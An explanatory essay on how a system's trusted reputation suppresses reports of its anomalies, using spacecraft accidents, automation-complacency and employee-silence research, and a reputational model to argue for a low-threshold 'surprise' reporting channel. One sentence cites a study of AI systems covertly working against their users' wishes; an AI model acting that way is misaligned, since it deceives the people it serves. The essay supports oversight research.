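# How a system's reputation for reliability suppresses reports of its anomalies, and how to build a reporting channel that resists it

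## How a good record can hide a system's faults

An organisation that runs an automated system, such as an accounting package, a rocket's flight software or an AI model, learns of the system's faults partly from instruments and partly from people. An operator sees a number that cannot be right, or a customer gets an answer that makes no sense, and reports it. People report a large share of faults even where automatic monitoring is extensive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and monitors detected the rest.

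When everyone around a system believes it is dependable, people who see it misbehave tend to suspect their own mistake first, and those who take their complaints tend to suspect user error too. As a result, much of what people saw is never recorded, and the organisation takes the low number of recorded faults as proof that the system is dependable. Well-known examples are Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office trusted over the people who ran its branches, and the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s.

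### Terms

An *anomaly* is system behaviour that users or operators did not expect and cannot explain, whether or not harm followed. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, includes departures from requirements and design documents, but also from "someone's perceptions or experiences". So a person can notice an anomaly without having the specification. An anomaly also need not be a fault, since many turn out to be a user's misunderstanding.

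A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) gives the example of a crane operator who drops a heavy load when nobody is standing underneath, and describes a near miss as an accident with a few ingredients missing. It cites studies that put near misses at two or three orders of magnitude above accidents, so they offer many chances to learn without anyone being harmed. The AI field has been slow to use them. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

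The *anomaly channel* is the whole route by which people report anomalies and receive, investigate, escalate and answer those reports. Escalating a report means passing it to someone with the authority to act. The channel includes official forms and, in practice, voicemail and conversations by the coffee machine.

A system has a *reputation for reliability* when people in an organisation share the belief that it seldom fails. That belief may rest on rigorous testing, long use, or the absence of complaints. *Discounting* a report means giving it less weight because people trust the system it concerns.

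### What a report has to get through

Between the odd behaviour and any decision about it, quite a lot has to go right:

1. Someone notices.
2. They suspect the system and not themselves.
3. They speak.
4. The person they tell believes them, at least enough to log a possible system fault.
5. Someone joins the report with others like it.
6. It reaches a person who can act on it.

A report that fails at any of these six steps is usually lost, so the fractions that get through each step multiply. If four reports in five get through each step, only about a quarter get through all six. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe much the same funnel for public databases of AI incidents. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. They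 write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively".

In April 1999, a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, which draws on the accident inquiry, the programme office regarded that software as "mature, stable" and believed it "had not experienced problems in the past". The office had nobody working on the software full time, and since 1994 it had halved its support for monitoring how the contractor developed and tested it.

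The fault was visible before launch. With the rocket on the pad, the software should have registered the Earth's rotation, but it gave a roll rate of zero. A guidance engineer at the launch site noticed, left a voicemail with the contractor in Denver, and emailed her supervisor, who was on vacation. Two engineers in Denver, one of whom had specified the filter values, played the message and called the supervisor, who was back at work by then. He couldn't find her email during the call and said he would call back. When he did, the engineer who had specified the filter values had left the room, and nobody in Denver ever spoke to the engineer who had seen the reading.

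Five months later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, and here the trouble started earlier in the sequence. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had navigated between planets successfully for 30 years, and investigators found a widespread perception that "orbiting Mars is routine". One piece of ground software used pounds of force where everything else expected newtons, an error by a factor of 4.45. Operators noticed strange data in its files, but NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) recounts that they discussed it informally and never resolved it. The laboratory had a formal procedure for reporting such anomalies, called Incident, Surprise, Anomaly. The investigation board's report for NASA found that the team had not fully adopted it and that nobody had filed a report about the anomalies affecting this software, so a manager who checked the formal log would not have seen them.

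It is hard to tell how much of this was due to trust. Leveson calls complacency the root of most of the other failings in the five spacecraft accidents she reviewed, but accident reports are written with hindsight, and there were more ordinary causes too. The Orbiter's navigators, for example, were running three missions at once. The inquiries do not explain why engineers bypassed the formal reporting systems, and Leveson suggests that the systems may have been a nuisance to use. Still, reputation affected staffing. The Titan office assigned its limited staff to hardware because the software had given no trouble.

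Connecting related reports is a weak point even in organisations that pride themselves on handling failure. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) draws on interviews with ten people at a national space research centre and five engineers at four other high-reliability organisations. Learning from failures there was often informal and ad hoc, documentation had gaps, people left, and failures recurred. When a second person reports the same anomaly in such an organisation, there may well be nobody who remembers the first report.

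### The record that confirms itself

Complaints normally keep a system's reputation accurate. When the system fails, people complain, and the organisation repairs it and watches it more closely. Engineers call this a balancing loop because the response counteracts the problem. If people discount signs of failure, fewer failures lead to complaints, and a reinforcing loop can take over. The system's good reputation makes people less likely to report faults and others less likely to believe the reports. Fewer faults then enter the record, which improves the reputation and discourages reports further.

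*Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes a similar loop. When a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, workers stop mentioning small accidents and near misses, and management believes the system is getting safer when it has "merely been muted". Marais and Leveson also note that complacency is hard to detect because its effects are delayed. When an organisation cuts oversight after a run of good years, accidents do not rise straight away, so the cut looks justified.

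An invented example shows how large the distortion can get. An organisation runs two systems, and its staff trust only one of them. A "fault" here is an occasion when the system itself was wrong.

| | Trusted system | Distrusted system |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a year | 100 | 20 |
| Faults that someone notices | 50 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| Noticed faults that someone reports | 10 (20%) | 8 (80%) |
| Reports that the help desk logs as system faults | 1 (10%) | 4 (50%) |

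The trusted system has five times as many faults as the distrusted one but a quarter as many entries in its record, because only 1% of its faults are recorded, compared with 20% of the other system's. A manager who compared the two records would conclude that the distrusted system had four times as many faults, when it actually has a fifth as many. That estimate is wrong by a factor of twenty, the ratio between the two recording rates.

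People notice faults at the same rate in both columns, so noticing more of them would not correct the ranking. Of the trusted system's 100 faults, 50 went unnoticed. Another 40 were noticed by someone who didn't report them, and nine were reported to the help desk, which attributed them to something else. The record therefore omits 49 faults a year that somebody in the building had noticed, at least as something odd.

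Suppose that after a year of this loop, staff encouraged by the clean record report 15% of what they notice instead of 20%, and the help desk accepts 8% of those reports instead of 10%. The record would fall from one entry a year to 0.6, or one every twenty months. Reliability would appear to have improved by 40%, although nobody had changed the system. If staff instead began to treat the trusted system as they treat the other one, its record would rise from 1 entry a year to 20 without a single new fault, and whoever had fixed the channel would have to explain the apparent decline.

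The worse system ends up with the better record only when the gap in reporting is wider than the gap in quality. In this example, the trusted system has five times as many faults, but the distrusted system's faults are twenty times as likely to be recorded. If they were only three times as likely to be recorded, the trusted system would still have the longer list of faults, but the list would understate how much worse it is.

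Real report counts do change this much for reasons unrelated to safety. Marais and Leveson note that reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting them, and fell to about a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. The number of near-collisions presumably did not change in the same way. Gnoni and Saleh conclude that the number of near-miss reports is not a credible sign of either safety or danger.

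The same doubt applies to statistics on AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares growth in the use of AI with an index of recorded incidents and finds use rising substantially faster, which is good news if the index is reliable. However, the comparison rests on three annual data points, and the paper acknowledges that reputational incentives discourage companies from disclosing AI failures, whose true incidence in businesses is unknown. The rate of recorded incidents could fall because systems became safer or because people trusted them more and reported fewer problems. Mengesha and colleagues note more generally that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given use does harm.

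Individual users add to the gap between the faults that occur and those that are recorded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search of posts on X for cases of AI systems covertly working against their users' wishes, warns that many people who meet unexpected behaviour may not report it or may not see that it matters. It concludes that the true rate of such cases is almost certainly higher than the recorded one, by an unknown amount. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for collecting reports of accidents and near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that AI incident databases depend instead on voluntary reports and largely on public information.

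### Cover-ups and whistleblowing

A self-confirming record can hide faults without anyone deliberately covering them up. Each of the 49 missing faults in the example could have gone missing because the user honestly thought they had pressed the wrong key, and the help desk thought so too. Punishing concealment doesn't prevent these mistakes and may make the problem worse. Marais and Leveson argue that disciplining individual workers for incidents encourages all workers to hide problems, which would leave an organisation with deliberate concealment as well as honest mistakes.

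Whistleblowing also differs from reporting an anomaly. A whistleblower alleges misconduct, often by going above the people responsible, and usually knows roughly what they did. Someone reporting an anomaly need not be accusing anyone and often cannot say what is wrong. The Titan engineer saw a roll rate of zero and felt that it should be something else. A misconduct hotline is poorly suited to that kind of report. An anomaly can later lead to whistleblowing if managers learn that the report was right and bury it, but most anomalies never come close to that.

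### Why some disbelief is reasonable

Some systems, though, have clean records because they are reliable. Most complaints about such a system come from user error, so its help desk has reason to lean towards that explanation.

Taking every complaint seriously also takes a lot of work. Gnoni and Saleh report that employees in the oil and gas, chemical and construction industries each file between 0.5 and four near-miss reports a year, so a medium-sized company can expect hundreds or thousands annually. False alarms clog the system and draw effort away from the reports that matter. AI developers also have automated monitors, and Sidhu and colleagues expect the burden of checking their alerts to grow as the systems grow. A channel that treated each complaint as a probable fault would soon be so full that staff would stop reading it and miss the real faults.

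Suppose the trusted system's ten genuine reports arrive among 490 mistaken ones. A clerk who closes all 500 as user error is right 98% of the time but dismisses every real fault that anyone reported. Each closure was reasonable, since any one report was probably mistaken. But nobody usually looks at a closed complaint again, so staff treat the next report of the same odd result as if it were the first. Anyone who runs a trusted system therefore needs a way to keep the reports they doubt. The clerk could, for example, write "probably user error" next to what the user saw and file the report where staff would find it if a second complaint came in.

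## Deciding which oddities staff should report

Staff can report an anomaly only if they notice it. When an automated system rarely shows anything unusual, operators monitor it less closely than they should, which psychologists call *automation complacency*.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a PC-based flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at catching the routine's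 misses than those in the variable-reliability group.

So constant performance seems to dull attention even when it is consistently poor, as it was for some of the steady routines. But when participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Most people who use a trusted system at work have other things to do, such as the accounts or seeing patients, and no time set aside to watch the software.

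Real systems also fail much less often than most laboratory ones. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. In the second of two studies, the automation failed only once in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and people monitoring a highly reliable system got worse with experience. Those who reported more trust monitored less well, as Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also found in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. The experienced staff an organisation relies on to spot trouble may therefore be the ones who watch least closely.

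### Checking the work of an AI agent

Decades-old cockpit simulator studies are weak evidence of how people oversee AI today, but recent experiments point the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, the fault was silent, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

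People fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the compulsory checks, but much of this extra work could not have exposed the fault. In one task, billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

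In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault. In five of those, they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant; nothing alerted them, and they carried on. Five is a small number, but these cases are the closest to the anomalies that never reach a reporting channel because nobody recognizes them.

A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, the best time to ask staff what else they have seen is right after a known failure, before they see the system work correctly again.

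Other studies suggest that this isn't limited to one set of programming puzzles. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where a human check ought to be most useful. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In three user studies described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy. When staff tell a manager they are happy with a system's output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the output is correct.

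### When people do lose trust

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) seems to contradict all this, because it found that people abandon algorithms too readily. In the first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the student's true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

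The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies, which each had between 206 and 1,036 participants. Yet people who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had just watched it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who thinks little of picking a slow route to work but loses confidence in a satnav that makes the same mistake.

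The reaction may be milder with generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had been expected to perform as well as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents, but the average bid dropped by only 6.

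Algorithm aversion contributes little to a reporting channel. Dietvorst's participants showed their loss of confidence by picking another forecaster. An employee who similarly goes back to a spreadsheet, quietly, has noticed a fault but left no record of it.

The two bodies of research can be reconciled because their participants had different amounts of help in seeing errors. Dietvorst's participants saw the true answer after each forecast, while those in the monitoring experiments had to notice errors themselves. Dissanayake's participants faced both situations, and they readily identified faults when a check failed but missed most of the silent ones. Failures that people do recognize have a large effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an automated aid's failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

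Whether people might be to blame for an error probably matters as well. People who only watched a model forecast students' grades had no hand in its errors. Users of generative AI write the prompts themselves, and Anthis and colleagues point out that they are unsure whether they or the tool are at fault. A bookkeeper whose totals won't balance may have the same doubt, because she typed the entries herself.

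*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) provides a little experimental support for this. People tried to recognise an image, received an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer. When the recommendation was wrong, their trust in the aid fell more if the final outcome was bad, and marginally more if their first answer had been right. Someone whose first answer was right has good grounds for blaming the aid. But that effect was marginal, and none of these experiments varied who would take the blame, so this part of the explanation is more of a guess than the part about unmistakable errors.

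If the explanation is roughly right, an organisation that lets staff decide what to report will hear mostly about obvious errors that the machine clearly caused, many of which it would probably have found anyway. It won't hear about the ambiguous ones, including some that skilled people have been puzzling over for months.

### What the Orbiter's navigators saw

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is one such case. The error in units affected a file that described small thruster firings. The spacecraft fired its thrusters to shed momentum from its reaction wheels, the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. The firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the file understated the effect of every one.

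According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), format errors made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators worked from the contractor's e-mails about when firings took place. They began using corrected files in April 1999 and saw within a week that the numbers were too small. They could not easily tell by how much, because they measured the spacecraft's motion along the line of sight from Earth and most of the thrust was at right angles to it.

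The discrepancy persisted through the spring and summer. As the Orbiter neared Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways, and the method that used only Doppler data (shifts in the frequency of the radio signal) consistently put it closer to the planet than the other two did. Nobody resolved the disagreement. A course correction on 15 September aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. Over the following week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit it fell to 110. The Orbiter could survive at altitudes down to 80 kilometres. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared for one and did not attempt it. Later calculations put the actual closest approach at about 57 kilometres.

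Four days after losing the spacecraft, the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the error in units was discovered two days later. The same question might have taken longer to answer in April, without a loss to focus people's attention, but there were five months in which to ask it.

The navigators raised the problem by e-mail instead of filing the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report. NASA found that some of the team did not understand the purpose of the formal report, which the board blamed on poor training. The navigators also seem to have gained confidence from another mission. They assumed that the Orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, which was already in service, and so learned too little about the differences. They did not know until long after launch that the Orbiter was calculating its own velocity changes, in the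 correct units, and sending them to Earth. Comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

In its second report, the board placed the lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems "at the heart of the mission's navigation mishap" (NASA, 2000). It blamed project leaders for failing to give workers the sense of authority and responsibility that would have led them to broadcast what they found. It concluded only that the teams "may have identified" the discrepancies if they had reported them formally. In its first report, in November 1999, the board had already recommended a low threshold for reporting while the Mars Polar Lander was still on its way. It wanted the Lander's managers to train the whole team in the reporting procedure, review all current anomalies, file reports where appropriate, and "encourage any issue to be written up".

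### Where to set the threshold

An organisation can ask staff to report when harm has occurred, when the system has broken a written rule or requirement, or when it has surprised them. The Orbiter roughly illustrates how this choice affects the timing of reports. Staff asked to report only harm would have had nothing to report until 23 September, when the spacecraft was already lost.

In this case, a channel for broken rules would have received its report six days after a channel for accidents. The interface specification required newton-seconds, so the file broke a written rule from the start. But the people using the data assumed that it complied, and nobody discovered otherwise until 29 September, although the navigators had been surprised in April.

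A low threshold produces more reports. The earlier invented example had a trusted system with 50 noticed faults a year, of which staff reported ten, along with 490 oddities that turned out to be mistakes. Suppose staff had been reporting one oddity in five, whether or not it was a fault, and now report everything that meets the threshold. Suppose also that two of the 50 faults do visible harm and ten break a requirement that the observer knows about.

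| Staff report when | Faults reported, of 50 noticed | Reports in a year | Share that are mistaken | Earliest report on the Orbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm has occurred | 2 | 5 | 60% | 23 September |
| the system has broken a known rule | 10 | 50 | 80% | 29 September |
| the system surprised them | 50 | 2,500 | 98% | April |

Reports of surprise should be judged by how much time it takes to find each additional fault, even though 49 out of 50 of them are wrong. Asking staff to report surprises rather than only broken rules brings in 40 more faults and 2,450 more reports. If someone needs ten minutes to read and file each report, that is a little over 400 hours, or about ten hours per additional fault. That is absurd for software that books meeting rooms, but very little time for a machine that delivers radiation. Investigation takes extra time, but an organisation can take in every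 surprise and investigate only some, and an AI developer can still use severity to decide which ones its senior staff hear about.

The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. If staff sent in 25,000 reports for the same 50 faults, reading them would take over 4,000 hours and require two full-time clerks. The risk that Gnoni and Saleh describe, of false alarms crowding out the reports that matter, would then be serious. An organisation with that many reports might ask staff to report every surprise only in one department, or only in the first month after an update, and keep a higher threshold otherwise.

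Asking staff to report only broken rules works best where written rules cover nearly every case. That is seldom true of generative AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking unforeseen outputs as one of the main reasons to monitor AI after release, and nobody can write a specific rule against an output they did not foresee. Methods for this kind of monitoring are still immature, and practitioners at the workshops that informed the paper repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents.

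Staff won't report a fault that doesn't surprise them, however low the reporting threshold is. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants recognised the silent fault in at most 32 of the 71 tasks. No reporting rule would have revealed the fault in the other 39, so an organisation needs tests to find faults like those.

### Reporting a surprise without claiming a fault

The wording of the threshold also changes what staff have to claim when they report something. To report a fault, a person has to believe that the system is wrong, which means ruling out their own mistake, and this is harder the better the system's reputation is. They can report a surprise if they know what they expected and what they saw. The Titan engineer who saw a roll rate of zero could have reported it as a surprise without knowing anything about filter constants.

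It also separates noticing an oddity from diagnosing it, which often takes different skills. Among Dissanayake's participants, beginners in the programming language fixed about 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%. A beginner who sees a strange balance may not know why it is strange, but can pass it on to someone who does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that an organisation distributes among people. An operator may watch single outputs while developers analyse the system's behaviour over time. On that view, a radiologist who finds an odd result in one scan needn't decide whether the software is drifting, because someone with a thousand scans can do that.

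None of the experiments above tested a reporting form, so the case for this wording rests on the Orbiter and on reasoning about what stops people from reporting. The wording won't remove the fear of speaking up, because a report of surprise still has a name on it and can still annoy someone. The Laboratory's procedure already had the word "surprise" in its title, but the low written threshold didn't help a team in which some people did not know what the form was for.

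The instruction therefore has to address the excuses people make to themselves for not reporting. Staff should report a surprise even if they think they caused it, and even if it went away when they tried again. With older software, a fault that didn't repeat was often the user's mistake. But Rao and colleagues note that an AI system may behave differently, even vastly so, when given the same input twice, so a sensible second answer doesn't show that the user imagined the first.

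Rao and colleagues list how much of this work to ask of users as an open question. One way to ask less is to have the recipient file the report. The Orbiter's navigators had already described what puzzled them in e-mails. If a standing rule had required recipients to enter such messages in the formal log, there would have been a report in the spring of 1999, and the navigators would not have had to decide whether they had something to report.

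## Why people who notice an anomaly keep quiet

An employee who notices something odd and suspects the system more than herself still has to tell someone. The Orbiter's navigators at least sent e-mails, but many people mention the problem only to whoever sits next to them.

People fear looking paranoid when they report a fault that everyone around them considers very unlikely. They often have little evidence beyond their own account of what happened, and even a well-meaning listener who decides they made a mistake may remember that the next time they report something.

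### What employees don't tell their managers

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not.

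People most often avoided discussing the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it (35%). Most anomaly reports would belong in the second category. One man at an electronics firm said all his colleagues were frustrated with a system that didn't work properly, but "nobody in Texas is responding".

In a sample of 40 people, 30% said they had kept quiet for fear of a label such as "troublemaker", "tattletale" or "complainer". Others feared damaging a relationship (27.5%), thought speaking up would achieve nothing (25%), feared punishment (22.5%) or worried about harming someone else (20%). Only one person separates each of these reasons from the next, so their order means little. But a ban on retaliation, however well enforced, seems likely to address only one of several common worries. About a third also mentioned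 their own inexperience or low rank.

These employees mostly feared labels about their loyalty and temperament. A man at a non-profit came closest to describing a fear of looking paranoid. When he suggested new ideas in a meeting, he said, senior managers looked at him "as if I was crazy", and they later sent him unkind e-mails. He then became more careful about speaking.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it. A manager who hears nothing from a whole team may well take the silence for agreement.

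The 85% figure is not a good estimate for workers in general. Milliken and colleagues recruited from part-time MBA classes, told the students what the study was about and entered volunteers in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. The sample was also fairly young. Someone who had kept quiet once in four years counted the same as someone who kept quiet every week, so the figure doesn't measure what share of concerns went unreported.

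Some people keep quiet without feeling afraid. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used four studies to examine the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The first study interviewed employees at a large corporation, who were reluctant to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then examined whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper's finding that reluctance is sometimes felt less as intense fear than as "a sense of inappropriateness".

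A reader's summary of the research, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs:

- The boss will take criticism of a process or product personally, because he or she is identified with it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The belief about solid data is especially a problem for anomalies, because the people who notice them can't explain them. An employee who waits for solid data will have to investigate the system herself, probably without access to its logs, and if she can't get the data she will never report the anomaly. The belief about the boss matters more when the boss chose the system or has vouched for it publicly.

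People with little power seem more likely to keep quiet. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison, See and Pan found this in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. Being on good terms with the boss may not solve the problem. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of staff at a large healthcare organisation, suggests that a good relationship makes people more willing to pass on bad news. But Milliken's interviewees also kept quiet to protect relationships they valued. One engineer didn't want to offend a partner who gave him access to a lot of information.

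### How managers judge people who challenge them

Employees who expect speaking up to hurt them may be right. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared people who spoke up to change an accepted policy or practice with people who spoke up to support one. He ran a field study covering 281 restaurants, followed by two experiments. For the field study, he collected data from store managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Managers gave lower performance ratings to people who challenged the status quo more, and endorsed those people's ideas less. Managers' perceptions of loyalty and threat helped explain both results.

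Some of this could occur in the field because weaker performers complain more, but that can't explain the experimental results if Burris assigned the type of comment himself. A bigger uncertainty is whether an anomaly report counts as a challenge. "The totals look wrong to me" is a remark about software, but it could easily sound like a challenge to a manager who has spent two years persuading everyone to use that software.

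Speaking up doesn't always backfire. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* reports that some earlier studies found benefits for employees who try to improve things, while others argued that they suffer for it. Managers also tend to think of themselves as open. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes research in which most employees thought it important to frame messages to a manager positively, but only about a third of managers said they preferred that. Half of the managers said they considered the strengths and weaknesses of the employee giving the message.

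When a report is hard to check, a manager can sensibly consider the reputation of the employee who made it when deciding whether to believe it. The report then affects the employee's reputation.

### When an honest report makes the reporter look incompetent

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) present an economic theory of this problem in *Reputational cheap talk*. They show that an expert who wants to seem well informed, and who cannot prove what she has observed, will often not report it truthfully, even if nobody punishes bad news.

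Suppose half of an organisation's staff are competent and read a system correctly 90% of the time. The rest are right 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Their manager can't tell them apart, so she gives anyone who speaks a 50% chance of being competent. Everyone believes there is a 5% chance that the system is at fault. This is the *prior*, the probability given to a fault before anyone considers the report. If everyone says honestly what they saw, the manager can reason as follows:

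1. A competent person says "fault" when there is a fault and she reads it correctly (5% × 90% = 4.5%), or when there is no fault and she misreads the system (95% × 10% = 9.5%). Together that is 14% of the time.
2. Anyone else says "fault" 50% of the time, whatever the system is doing.
3. Of 100 competent people and 100 others, 14 and 50 respectively will say "fault". So someone who says "fault" has a 14 in 64 chance of being competent, or 22%.
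4. The remaining 86 competent people and 50 others say "fine". Someone who says "fine" has an 86 in 136 chance of being competent, or 63%.

Now suppose the prior is 50%, perhaps because the system is new and nobody trusts it yet. Competent people then say "fault" 45% + 5% = 50% of the time, as often as the others. The manager therefore learns nothing about competence from either answer, and her estimate stays at 50%. The staff are equally skilled and the manager reasons correctly in both cases, so the difference in her estimates comes only from the system's reputation.

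An employee who reports honestly can't count on the truth to vindicate her, because she has to decide what to say before she knows whether she is right. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the manager does learn the truth before judging her. With the numbers above, an employee who turns out to be right has a 64% chance of being competent (90 out of 140), and one who turns out to be wrong has a 17% chance (10 out of 60).

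If she doesn't know how competent she is, she should expect to read the system correctly 70% of the time, the average for the staff. False alarms then make up 28.5% of all cases (95% × 30%), and real faults that she reads correctly make up 3.5% (5% × 70%). So when she sees what looks like a fault, the chance that it is real is only 11%, and if she reports it, she will probably turn out to be wrong. The table shows how competent she will look, on average, once the truth is known.

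| Prior of a fault | Chance that the fault she saw is real | Her expected standing if she says "fault" | Her expected standing if she says "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 31% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 5% | 11% | 22% | 59% |
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |

Someone who sees a fault does better by reporting it when the prior probability of a fault is 50%, but much better by hiding it when the prior is 5%. With these numbers, Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition for everyone to be honest is that the prior lies between 30% and 70%. Below 30%, people who see a fault gain by saying "fine". Once everyone says "fine" whatever they see, the answer no longer raises the manager's estimate of each person, which returns to 50%. The staff then gain nothing, and the manager never hears about the faults.

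Staff benefit from reporting honestly only if their average error rate is no higher than the prior probability of a fault. If that prior is 5%, they must be right at least 95% of the time on average. If everyone believes the system fails once in a thousand uses, they must be right at least 99.9% of the time. This threshold depends on the failure rate people believe in, so a bad system with a good reputation discourages reports just as much as a good system does.

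An employee who knows she is competent still has a reason to keep quiet, though a weaker one than the average employee has. When she sees a fault, she has a 32% chance of being right. She can expect a standing of 32% if she reports it and 49% if she doesn't.

The expert in the model cares only about her reputation, while most people also want to prevent an accident, and some will accept looking foolish to do it. The model also assumes that false alarms and missed faults damage her reputation equally. In reality, an employee who called a radiation machine "fine" just before it burned a patient might never recover professionally, which is a strong reason to speak up. But the manager in the model always learns the truth, whereas in most offices nobody investigates an unreported anomaly, so silence is safer than the table suggests. The model leaves out retaliation, friendship and a sense of futility,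 all of which came up in Milliken's interviews. The managers Burris studied reacted to perceived disloyalty and threat, which have nothing to do with accuracy.

Still, the model implies that asking staff to report surprises instead of faults, as the previous section recommended, won't entirely remove the risk to their reputation. Competent people are surprised less often by a reliable system, so a manager can draw the same conclusion from "that surprised me" as from "that's a fault". The problem arises because the manager can't check what the employee saw, so it helps more to include a saved output, a log or a screenshot that lets her judge the system directly. Keeping reports from the people who decide on promotions would help too.

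In a companion paper, *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert who wants to look well informed can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its intensity. A listener can't tell someone slightly uneasy from someone convinced that disaster is coming, because either might choose her words to make an impression. Asking reporters "how serious is this?" may therefore produce less information than asking what happened and what they have ruled out.

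### Columbia, 2003

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when people speak up several times and then stop. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank. According to NASA (2011), it was moving at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the shuttle when it hit the underside of the left wing. It struck near the carbon panels that protected the wing's leading edge from the heat of re-entry.

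Engineers reviewing film of Columbia's launch noticed the debris strike the next day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so they asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for images of the wing in orbit. That same afternoon, before anyone had begun an analysis, managers indicated that they saw no safety issue and no need to work on it over the holiday weekend.

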